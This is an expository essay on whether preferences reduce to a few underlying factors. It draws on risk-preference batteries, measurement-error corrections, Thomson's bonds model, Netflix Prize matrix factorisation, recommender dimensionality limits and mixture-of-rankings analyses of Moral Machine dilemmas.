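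| Kind of measure | Number | Average correlation with others of the same kind | Average correlation with itself after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 22 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Reported activities | 8 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Choice tasks | 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Scores on questionnaires and choice tasks correlated at only 0.06 on average. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost like those of random rankings.

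They then fitted a model in which each measure depends on a general factor, called R, and may also depend on one of seven narrower factors, such as recreational or financial risk. All the factors together explained 31 per cent of the variation, and R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it explained little or none of the variation in the choice tasks. A stricter version of the model kept 13 measures, none of them choice tasks, and explained 53 per cent of their variation.

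The battery contained more than twice as many questionnaires as tasks, which makes a factor that reflects questionnaires more likely to emerge. However, the tasks hardly correlated with one another, so adding more tasks like them would probably not have produced a strong factor for tasks.

Part of the explanation may be that questionnaires and tasks cover different amounts of behaviour. People asked whether they generally take risks can think back over many episodes in their lives, and different questionnaires may bring the same episodes to mind. A balloon task records behaviour in one unfamiliar situation on one occasion. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences anew in each task, as Slovic argued, and that tasks also draw on different strategies and mental processes. They mention small payments as another possible reason, but people answered the questionnaires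 consistently without any payment.

Choices between lotteries have something in common, but it does not seem to extend to tasks involving balloons, cards or traffic, or to what people say about themselves. This could explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Many of the choice tasks in *Econographics* correlate strongly, but its risk measures are nearly all price lists for simple lotteries. Frey and colleagues also found that their lottery tasks shared a factor, although it was less stable over time than R.

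Later evidence confirms the difference in stability. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for choice tasks. Among activities, reliability ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. Agreement between different measures was low.

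### How noise multiplies traits

Random error weakens correlations. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Suppose ten choice tasks all measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.25. Every pair of tasks will correlate at 0.25 instead of 1. The first factor will account for 32.5 per cent of the variation and each of the others for 7.5 per cent. A researcher who wants to explain 60 per cent of the variation will need five factors, although there is only one trait.

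We can use the formula to check whether noise explains the weak correlations among the tasks. Dividing the average correlations in Frey and colleagues' study by the average retest correlations raises the figure for tasks from 0.08 to 0.17 and for questionnaires from 0.20 to 0.29. If the tasks were only as reliable as Bagaïni and colleagues estimate for such measures in general, their corrected figure would be 0.32, about the same as for questionnaires, so the tasks could have more in common than they appear to. But the correlation between tasks and questionnaires rises from 0.06 to only 0.11 or 0.15, depending on which reliabilities we use. These are rough calculations from averages, but Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and also found that the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. They did not extract factors from the corrected correlations, because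 dividing by very low reliabilities had inflated some of them.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, correct for measurement error more carefully. They replicated three classic experiments with Caltech students and found that the results changed substantially after the correction. Their method requires two similar questions about the same thing, such as price lists for two slightly different lotteries, and the errors in the two answers must be unrelated.

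Suppose risk tolerance and patience truly correlate at 0.6 and each has a variance of 1. Each answer adds independent error, also with a variance of 1. An answer about risk then has a variance of 2, but its covariance with an answer about patience is still 0.6, because independent errors don't affect covariance. An ordinary regression of the patience answers on the risk answers divides the covariance by the variance and gives $0.6/2=0.3$, half the true value.

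The remedy is to use the second risk answer as what economists call an instrument for the first. We divide the covariance between patience and the second risk answer by the covariance between the two risk answers:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{patience},\,\text{risk}_2)}{\text{Cov}(\text{risk}_1,\,\text{risk}_2)}=\frac{0.6}{1}=0.6$$

In real data, the estimate depends slightly on which risk answer serves as the instrument and which of the two patience answers we use. Gillen and colleagues combine the four possible estimates in a single regression to use all the information. The result equals the correlation here because the two traits have the same variance, but otherwise it needs rescaling.

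Chapman and colleagues used this method throughout. When they used uncorrected averages, the components stayed much the same, so the correction affects the size of the correlations more than the grouping of the measures. The correction removes only errors that differ between the two answers. Someone in an unusually bold mood will answer both price lists boldly, and the mood will be counted as part of the trait. A person's answers to two lists in the same survey can therefore agree well even if the person would answer both differently a month later.

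### How error can create a trait

Errors that two measures share have the opposite effect and make unrelated things correlate. Chapman and colleagues measured dislike of unknown odds by taking the value a person put on a draw from an urn with a known half-and-half mix of colours and subtracting the value they put on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix. They measured dislike of two-stage lotteries by taking the same known-urn value and subtracting the value of a draw from an urn whose mix was itself chosen at random. Anyone who overstates the value of the known urn by 500 points will therefore score 500 points too high on both measures.

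This effect can be large. If all three valuations were pure noise with the same variance $v$, each difference would have a variance of $2v$ and the two differences would have a covariance of $v$, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if no one had any attitude to either kind of urn. Chapman and colleagues avoided this by having participants value each urn twice, with different prizes, and pairing the first score for one attitude with the second score for the other. The correlation of 0.47 they report is therefore not an artefact of the shared subtraction.

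The form of the question can have a similar effect. The two risk components in *Econographics* closely match two forms of question. One contains the lists on which people state what sure amount would replace a lottery, and the other contains the lists on which they state how large a lottery's prize would have to be. Chapman and colleagues think the form of a list determines whether people start from a lottery they might give up or from money they might risk. If so, the two components reflect real differences between people, but in how they respond to two kinds of question.

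Questionnaires have even more in common, because most ask for a rating and some people habitually choose high ratings. Frey and colleagues also gave the questionnaires in a fixed order within the same part of the day. They reply that the choice tasks were also given together but correlated little, and that the order could not explain stability over six months. But a lasting habit of giving high ratings could explain both the correlations and the stability. Better evidence that questionnaires measure more than this habit comes from a meta-analysis they cite on the related trait of impulsivity. People's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, and a personal rating habit could not produce that agreement. Behavioural tasks correlated with the descriptions by others at only about 0.1.

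The link between R and risky activities may also be partly due to how the questions were worded. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) points out that a widely used questionnaire asks how likely people are to do something risky, which mixes liking a risk with taking it. The study instead asked how attracted people were to risks in each area of life and counted their risky behaviour separately. As its title indicates, a general taste for risk predicted behaviour less well than one might expect.

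### One factor without one cause

Even a factor free of all these errors may not correspond to anything that causes people's choices. This argument began over a century ago with intelligence tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general ability that contributes to every test, plus a specific ability for each. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the data did not require a general ability. Many independent influences, which Thomson called bonds, would produce the same correlations if each test drew on some of them and the sets overlapped.

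The same reasoning applies to risk. In this invented example, six unrelated influences each make people more likely to take two kinds of risk.

| Influence | Smoking | Gambling | Skiing | Leaving a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends who go out a lot | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Little fear of illness or injury | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Stress at work | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Love of competition | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Savings | | ✓ | | ✓ |
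| No children | | | ✓ | ✓ |

If every influence has a variance of 1 and a person's score for each activity is the sum of its three influences, each score has a variance of 3. Any two activities share exactly one influence, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is one third. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. One factor accounts for half the variation and no other stands out, so a researcher might call that factor a taste for risk, even though no influence in the table affects more than two activities.

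Thomson's version used many more influences. If each test draws at random on a fraction $p_i$ of a large stock of influences, the expected correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$. A single general factor that correlates $\sqrt{p_i}$ with each test implies the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the two models cannot be distinguished statistically, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

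Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model amounts to Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson did not offer the bonds as an accurate description of how the mind physically operates. This is a fair point for predicting test scores, but the difference between the models matters to someone who wants to change behaviour or is looking for the gene or brain region behind R.

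The stability of R does not settle the question. In the example, the sum of all four activities counts each of the six influences twice, so it will also be stable if those influences last. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of online notes, suggests a geometric test. If one factor were the only lasting influence on four scores, everybody's scores would lie along a single line in four-dimensional space once random error was removed, whereas Thomson's model allows them to lie anywhere. Averaging many repeated measurements would remove most of the error. But Spearman's model also includes a lasting ability specific to each test, which would scatter the scores in the same way, so the geometric test can rule out only a simpler model than his.

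Correlations with outside variables are more informative. If churchgoing were related to generosity only through a single underlying trait, its correlation with each measure of generosity should be roughly proportional to how strongly that measure reflects the trait. The four main measures in *Econographics* have similar weights on the generosity component, from 0.39 to 0.51. But church attendance correlates at 0.19 with both measures of returning money, 0.08 with trusting a stranger and 0.04 with giving to a stranger, with standard errors of about 0.045. This suggests more than one cause, and the measures divide the same way in the eight-component version. The evidence is weak because the same table has well over a hundred correlations, and a few will show such patterns by chance. Churchgoing might also directly affect how much money people return, however many traits lie behind generosity.

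An experiment would be more decisive. In the example, giving people savings would make them more likely to gamble or leave a job, but not to smoke or ski. If one taste for risk drove all four activities, changing that taste would change them all, in proportion to how strongly each depends on it. Neither Frey and colleagues nor Chapman and colleagues tried to change anyone's preferences.

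## Film ratings and the Netflix Prize: from two factors to fifteen hundred

A study with 1,000 or 1,500 participants can easily miss a weak factor, so the between-person claim needs a test on much more data. In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 ratings, each from one to five stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. Even so, almost 99 per cent of the possible pairs of customer and film have no rating. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012) report that the average customer had rated 209 films and that the 1,000 most-rated films received 62.5 per cent of all ratings. Almost half the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*.

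Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict hidden ratings with an error 10 per cent lower than its own system's. To calculate the error, Netflix squared the gap between each predicted and actual rating, averaged the squares and took the square root. It used half of the hidden ratings for a public leaderboard, where its own system had an error of 0.9514 stars and the target was 0.8563. The other half decided the prize, with a target of 0.8572.

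Many contestants assumed that a person's preferences are "determined by a small number of unobserved factors", as Salakhutdinov and Mnih put it in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*. This is a claim about each individual, but the ratings are mainly evidence about how customers differ from one another.

### Predicting one rating

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method that came to dominate the contest. Matrix factorisation predicts the rating that person $i$ gives film $j$ as

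$$\hat r(i,j)=\mu+a_i+b_j+\sum_k w(i,k)\,x(j,k)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $a_i$ is how far the person's ratings tend to lie above or below it, and $b_j$ is the same for the film. The last term is the weighted sum of factors from the general factor model.

In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a customer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average customer. These offsets alone predict that Joe will give *Titanic* $3.7+0.5-0.3=3.9$ stars. To add two factors with invented numbers, suppose *Titanic* has values of 0.8 and −0.5 on them and Joe's weights are −0.5 and 0.4. The factors contribute $-0.5\times0.8+0.4\times(-0.5)=-0.6$, which lowers the prediction to 3.3 stars.

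None of these numbers is known in advance except the average. The fitting procedure chooses the rest to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{known }(i,j)}\bigl(r(i,j)-\hat r(i,j)\bigr)^2+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_j b_j^2+\sum_{i,k}w(i,k)^2+\sum_{j,k}x(j,k)^2\Bigr)$$

The first part is the squared error on the known ratings, and the second penalizes large offsets, weights and factor values. One way to find the minimum is to alternate between fitting the people's numbers and fitting the films' numbers, as NOMINATE does with legislators and roll calls.

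The penalty matters most for customers with few ratings. Suppose there is one factor, every film a customer has rated has the value 1 on it, and the customer always gives one star more than the offsets predict. Without a penalty, the customer's weight would be 1 after a single film. With $\lambda=4$, it is 0.2 after one film and 0.9 after 36, so the model relies mainly on the offsets until it has enough evidence of the customer's taste.

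### From stars to choices

Predicted ratings imply pairwise choices. If *Kill Bill* has an offset of 0.3 and factor values of −0.6 and 0.9 (again invented), Joe's predicted rating for it is 4.36, so he should pick it over *Titanic*. His own offset lowers both predictions equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Titanic*'s film offset is 0.2 higher, but the factors add 1.26 more to his predicted rating for *Kill Bill* than to his rating for *Titanic*. Each film's offset is the same for everybody, so the film offsets correspond to the pooled claim, while the factors correspond to the between-person claim.

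The number of factors carries over less well from ratings to choices, because a star scale can distort utilities without changing any choice. Suppose two people have weights of 1 and 2 on a single factor, and two films have values of 1 and 2. The first person's utilities are 1 and 2, and the second person's are 2 and 4, so the table of utilities has rank one. If the scale stops at 3, the second person's ratings become 2 and 3. These are not a multiple of the first person's ratings, so the table of ratings has rank two, although both people still prefer the same film. Ratings can also hide a preference, since someone who gives two films five stars might still reliably choose one over the other. And we can't tell from an error measured in stars what share of choices a model would predict correctly.

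### A few factors help most, but more keep helping

Koren and colleagues plotted the films on the first two factors and interpreted these factors as something like genres. The first runs from lowbrow comedy and horror aimed at men or teenagers, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to more serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second runs from mainstream films such as *Armageddon* to quirky independent ones such as *Punch-Drunk Love*. These descriptions are interpretations, as they would be for any factors. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are side by side on the plot, and only a third factor separates them.

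The errors in the table come from Feuerverger and colleagues, Koren and colleagues, and Salakhutdinov and Mnih.

| Prediction method | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 1.1296 |
| Each film's average | 1.0528 |
| Person and film offsets | 0.9841 |
| Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
| Ten factors, without separate offsets | 0.9197 |
| Many factors, with offsets and changes over time | 0.8799 |
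| Target for the prize | 0.8563 |
| Winning entry | 0.8554 |

The rows do not all use the same hidden ratings, which can shift an error by about 0.01, but the large differences are still clear. The offsets achieve about 60 per cent of the reduction in squared error from the simple average to the full model, which has factors and changes over time. Ten factors achieve about 85 per cent, although some of them must be capturing the effects of the missing offsets. Adding the rest of the full model to the offsets removes only about a fifth of the remaining squared error.

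The first few factors help most, but adding more still improves predictions. Koren and colleagues tried several versions of the model and found that each became more accurate as they added factors, up to 1,500 in the largest. The gains were small, as every version they plotted, from 40 factors upwards, had an error between about 0.875 and 0.91. But these were predictions of ratings the model had not been given, so the later factors must have captured real patterns. Some may be very narrow, such as a liking for one television series.

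A model with 1,500 factors does not show that film taste has 1,500 dimensions. Even a version that ignores changes over time has about 747 million weights and factor values, over seven times the number of ratings. Such a model can work only because the penalty keeps most of these numbers small, so a weak factor may be only partly present. Salakhutdinov and Mnih used a different version and penalty, and got their best results with 30 factors and similar results with 20 to 60.

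Winning the contest took more than one factor model. Koren and colleagues won two annual progress prizes with entries that combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorisation. They then joined other contestants to win the main prize in 2009. Letting a person's offset and weights change over time also helped, since someone who likes psychological thrillers one year may prefer crime dramas the next.

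The winners' error on the half that decided the prize was 0.856704, and a rival team's was 0.856714. Feuerverger and colleagues think this is close to the best anyone could do with these data, because people rate films inconsistently. That is plausible, but without repeated ratings we cannot rule out tastes that none of the methods captured.

### Low rank from many causes

Even if a few factors had been enough, they might have reflected many separate tastes. Udell and Townsend (*Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, 2019) object to the common explanation that tables of film ratings have low rank because a few meaningful genres describe the films. They consider tables in which each person has a list of $N$ hidden numbers, $\alpha_i$, each film has a list, $\beta_j$, and a function $f$ turns the two lists into a rating. The numbers must be bounded and the function must be very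 smooth, but $N$ can be enormous.

In words, their theorem is that a table of much lower rank can match every entry of a sufficiently large table to within a small error. In symbols, if $X_{ij}=f(\alpha_i,\beta_j)$ for $m$ people and $n$ films, then for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 there is a table $Y$ with

$$|X_{ij}-Y_{ij}|\le\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert\ \text{ for all } i,j,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Y)\le\left\lceil 8\ln(m+n+1)\left(1+\frac{2(C_u+C_v+1)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\right\rceil$$

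where $\lVert f\rVert$ is the largest absolute value of $f$, and $C_u$ and $C_v$ are constants that depend on the model but not on the size of the table. The rank therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of people and films.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion to approximate the function by a weighted sum over a huge number of factors. A random projection then reduces these factors to far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving every weighted sum. The number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of people and films and the geometric length of their lists of numbers, but not on how many factors there were before the projection.

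Udell and Townsend concluded that low rank can arise "no matter how many genres or topics generate the data". Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, accepts the proof but shows that this conclusion does not hold in general. The constants $C_u$ and $C_v$ grow very fast with $N$, so the bound does depend on the number of hidden variables. However, Budzinskiy proves that the dependence disappears if the rating is a smooth function of a weighted sum or of the squared distance between two points, as in the weighted-sum and ideal-point models. The objection therefore still applies to the two models that matter most here.

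The theorem is less informative for tables of realistic size. For a plain weighted sum, Budzinskiy uses the bound $9\ln(3mn)/\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of customers and films, and $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of the largest effect that the lengths of the people's and films' lists allow. For Netflix's table, $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives a rank of 21,569, which is useless because the table has only 17,770 columns. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the bound is 863. If tastes could shift a rating by at most two stars, a table of rank 863 could match their effect to within one star, even if there were a million separate tastes. The true rank may be well below the bound, but the theorem does not explain why as few as ten factors work so well. It does show that a small number of factors can approximate the effects of many causes, as Thomson's bonds did for intelligence tests.

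### Ratings that people choose to give

Customers decide which films to watch and which of those to rate, so the empty cells in the table are not a random sample. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service, about 65 per cent of whom said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The share who said they rated songs "very often" was 94 per cent for songs they loved, 78 per cent for songs they hated and 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about.

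Each user then rated ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these songs than among those the same people had chosen to rate. When a song appeared in both sets, the two ratings usually agreed well, so the users had not simply become stricter.

This kind of selection can hide a factor. Suppose half of all customers would give horror films five stars and the other half would give them one. The true average is 3 and the variance is 4. If 90 per cent of the fans but only 10 per cent of the others watch and rate these films, the recorded ratings have an average of 4.6 and a variance of 1.44. Almost two thirds of the variance is missing from the recorded ratings, and nearly everyone seems to enjoy horror.

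Selection can also exaggerate a factor if people skip the films they feel neutral about. *PUID* (2026) describes users who rate the films they enjoyed and ignore those they disliked, while *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) simulates users who mostly rate films they strongly liked or disliked. The radio survey fits the second pattern for songs that people have already heard, but listeners could also influence which songs the service played, which favours the first pattern. The direction of the bias in Netflix's data is therefore hard to guess.

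Testing on hidden ratings does not solve the problem, because customers chose to give those ratings too. A model can predict them well and still be wrong about the films that people avoid. However, knowing which films a customer chose to rate helps predict the ratings. Salakhutdinov and Mnih discarded some customers' ratings and kept only the list of films each had rated. Using only these lists for those customers, their model had an error of 1.0510, compared with 1.0726 from predicting each film's average rating.

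### What low-dimensional recommenders miss

A model with too few factors can have a low average error and still serve some people badly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses a majority who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. Suppose 90 people score ten popular films 1 and ten niche films 0, and another 10 people do the reverse. The table of scores has rank two. The best rank-one table reproduces the majority's scores exactly and accounts for 90 per cent of the total sum of squares, but it predicts a score of 0 for every film for the minority. A recommender that breaks these ties by popularity will offer the minority the films they don't want.

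Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern with real readers on the book site Goodreads, where their recommender mostly suggested popular books to people with niche tastes. When they altered the data so that many mainstream readers also appeared to read certain niche authors, those authors' natural readers got better suggestions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The recommender was a small language model rather than a matrix factorisation, so low rank may not have caused the problem.

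Using only a few factors also limits which films can rank first. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) gives an upper bound of about 316 million on the number of rankings of Netflix's films that a weighted sum of two factors can produce, which is enough for each customer to have a different one. But if a film's factor values are exactly the average of three other films' values, its score for every customer is the average of their scores, so it can never be anyone's clear favourite.

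Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions $d$ a model needs if every possible set of $k$ items out of $n$ is to come top for someone. They study document search, but the mathematics is the same, with people in place of queries and films in place of documents. If all the lists of numbers have length 1 and the chosen items must beat the rest by at least $2\gamma$, then

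$$d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For the top ten of 17,770 films and $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives a minimum of 35 dimensions. The true requirement is probably higher, since for sets of two from 100 items the formula gives 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they fitted the numbers directly to the answers. But real customers do not want every possible set of ten films.

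Ohsaka and Togashi tested how much the limit matters in practice. On MovieLens, a film data set, recommendations kept improving up to about 1,024 dimensions. The larger models they tested also did better on songs and product reviews. Models with few dimensions recommended popular items more often and drew on less of the catalogue, though some were almost as accurate as larger models.

A trained model can also use fewer dimensions than its designers gave it. *RankUp* (2026) reports that the internal representations in large advertising recommenders tend to collapse into a few dimensions, and treats this as a defect to fix. Low rank inside a trained recommender may therefore come from how it was built rather than from its users.

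A model's recommendations also affect the data it is later trained on. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this by giving a model half of each user's recorded likes, letting it recommend 50 items, adding any that the user was known to like, and training it again. On the song data, a model with 64 dimensions collected new data on only a small share of the songs, and the advantage of models with 128 or 256 dimensions grew over the next few rounds. On MovieLens, the larger models did worse than the small one in the first round but better afterwards, so a single test on hidden ratings would have favoured too few dimensions.

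## The Moral Machine: several rankings within one crowd

Models of film ratings give each customer a position on a set of axes. A model could instead divide a crowd into a few types of people, with a different ranking of the options for each type. Researchers have tried this alternative on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail.

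### Forty million decisions

In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve. Either way it would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another, and the user clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. To measure an attribute's effect, Awad and colleagues compared how often users spared characters with and without it, averaging over the other attributes.

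The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, so when the two were on opposite sides, they saved the young about three times in four. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but clear.

About 490,000 users also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion hardly affected their choices, and no characteristic divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to save women, for example. But people still disagreed. In a quarter of the choices between young and old, users spared the old, and the survey answers were little help in predicting which users would do so.

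Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They used an algorithm to group countries whose nine effects were similar in size, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit.

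These clusters are based on national averages, so a country can be in the middle of the Western cluster even if its citizens disagree in many ways. The algorithm also rescaled all nine attributes to have equal influence, so an attribute on which countries hardly differ counted as much as one on which they differ a lot.

### What the designers decided

The designers chose the attributes in advance, so no analysis of these data could find a tenth, such as whether a character has children. They also made users pick a side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this created preferences for inequality that people don't endorse. In their experiment, 87.7 per cent of people saved women when they had to choose between women and men. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did.

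The third option may have been attractive because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even then, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status, but 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. Paulo and Bigman later pointed out that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and proposed impartiality instead.

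The objection also matters for counting factors. Someone who gives gender almost no weight must still choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. If most people make the same choice, gender will look important in the pooled data.

### How consistent people make an inconsistent crowd

Pooling can also create inconsistency. Ana, Ben and Chi each ranked three flats consistently, but the majority's choices between the flats formed a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this paradox of voting in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

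A cycle needs at least three different rankings if everyone always follows their own, because with only two the larger camp wins every vote. But two are enough if people sometimes choose against their own ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of a crowd rank three options C, B, A, with a utility gap of 1 between neighbouring options, and the other 40 per cent rank them A, B, C, with gaps of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the crowd chooses A over B 51 per cent of the time, B over C 51 per cent, and C over A 54 per cent.

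The minority wins the two close comparisons because its members choose more consistently. Between A and C, both camps are fairly consistent, so the larger one wins. Both camps judge the options by the same factor, in opposite directions. Pooled choices can therefore form a cycle even when each person uses one criterion and people differ along one axis.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues use a model built on this idea. It assumes that each choice follows one of several rankings, picked at random with fixed probabilities. Within a ranking, the choice is sometimes a coin toss and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model:

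$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{A,k}-u_{B,k})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of using ranking $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made by coin toss under that ranking, and $u_{A,k}$ is the utility of option A in it. The model allows up to five rankings, but the fitting procedure favours putting most of the weight on a few.

Chawla and colleagues applied it to Moral Machine dilemmas with one character on each side. They used 50 options, each combining a kind of character with a crossing signal, such as a doctor crossing legally. They found three rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the comparisons, places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, places saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above saving children and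 pregnant women. They do not interpret the third, which has 15 per cent.

To summarise weights like these in one number, they calculate the effective number of rankings:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k\Bigr)$$

The effective number of rankings would be 3 if three rankings were equally common, and 1 if there were only one. The reported figure is 2.57 (95 per cent interval 2.48 to 2.67), with weights of roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. On the same dilemmas, seven language models ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 effective rankings.

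The narrow interval assumes that the model is correct, so it doesn't measure how sure we can be that the crowd contains about three rankings. If people's choices within one ranking don't follow the logistic curve, the fitting procedure may add another ranking to compensate. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors between options could have the same effect. In their simulations, the procedure recovered up to four true rankings well, but did worse when there were many similar rankings or when most choices were random.

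If the result is right, one number per character is not enough, so the pooled claim is false in its usual form. A weaker version would still hold, because three rankings of 50 characters need only 147 free utilities to describe the choices in 1,225 possible pairs. The model gives every character a separate utility in each ranking, and those utilities could depend on one attribute or on all nine, so the result is not evidence about how many criteria anyone uses.

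### Types and axes

We can sometimes describe the same crowd either as a few types of people or by a few axes of difference. If there are three types, each with its own utilities, the table of people by options has at most three different rows. Once we subtract each option's average, the table's rank is at most two, so two axes are enough to describe the differences among three types, and one axis is enough for two types.

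The reverse does not hold, because people can be spread out evenly along an axis without forming types. The Moral Machine results may be an example. The second ranking largely inverts the first, so the two could be the ends of a single axis with many people in between. Fitting a mixture model would still divide such a crowd into a few types, because mixture models always represent a population as a set of types.

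Counting factors by their eigenvalues cannot show whether a crowd contains distinct types or a continuous spread either, because eigenvalues depend only on variances and covariances, which can be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, we need several answers from each person. Suppose that in one crowd, half the people save a child over a doctor 79 per cent of the time and the other half do so 21 per cent of the time. In a second crowd, people's chances of saving the child are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. If we ask everyone the same question repeatedly, the share who always give the same answer is as follows.

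| Answers per person | Two types | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |

If each person gives at most three answers, we can't tell the two crowds apart, however many people we ask. With four answers each, the crowds differ slightly, and with ten they differ a lot.

The Moral Machine has almost no repeated questions. It draws most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so Awad and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a user would see one twice. Answers to different dilemmas can stand in for repeats, but only with a model of how the dilemmas are related. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses this approach, fitting a separate model to each of 1,303,778 voters and then summarising them all in a single model. This avoids assuming that voters fall into types. But each voter made only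 14 comparisons on average, too few to determine one person's weights on nine attributes.

Chawla and colleagues use even less information about individuals. Their model uses only the number of times each character beat each other character, not who made each choice. The 59 per cent is therefore a share of comparisons, which could mean that 59 per cent of people always protect the vulnerable or that everyone does so 59 per cent of the time.

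With pooled counts, the model can separate the rankings only by assuming that choices within each ranking follow a particular curve, and sometimes even that is not enough. For example, if two equally large camps have exactly opposite utilities, every pair splits 50 to 50, however strong their preferences are. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and Xia that some mixtures of this kind cannot be recovered from pairwise choices. Statisticians therefore often settle for a weaker condition, which allows exceptions as long as randomly chosen utilities would almost never produce one. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies this condition for crowds with two types of people.

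### The same question up to twenty times

Measuring how much one person wavers requires a different experiment. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they would be able to work. Participants had up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice per session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions for the analysis.

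Boerstler and colleagues measured a person's stability on a pair of patients as the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often, so the minimum is 50 per cent. Average stability was above 99 per cent on three pairs designed to be easy and 86 to 88 per cent on three designed to divide people. Only five of the 52 participants answered consistently on all six pairs.

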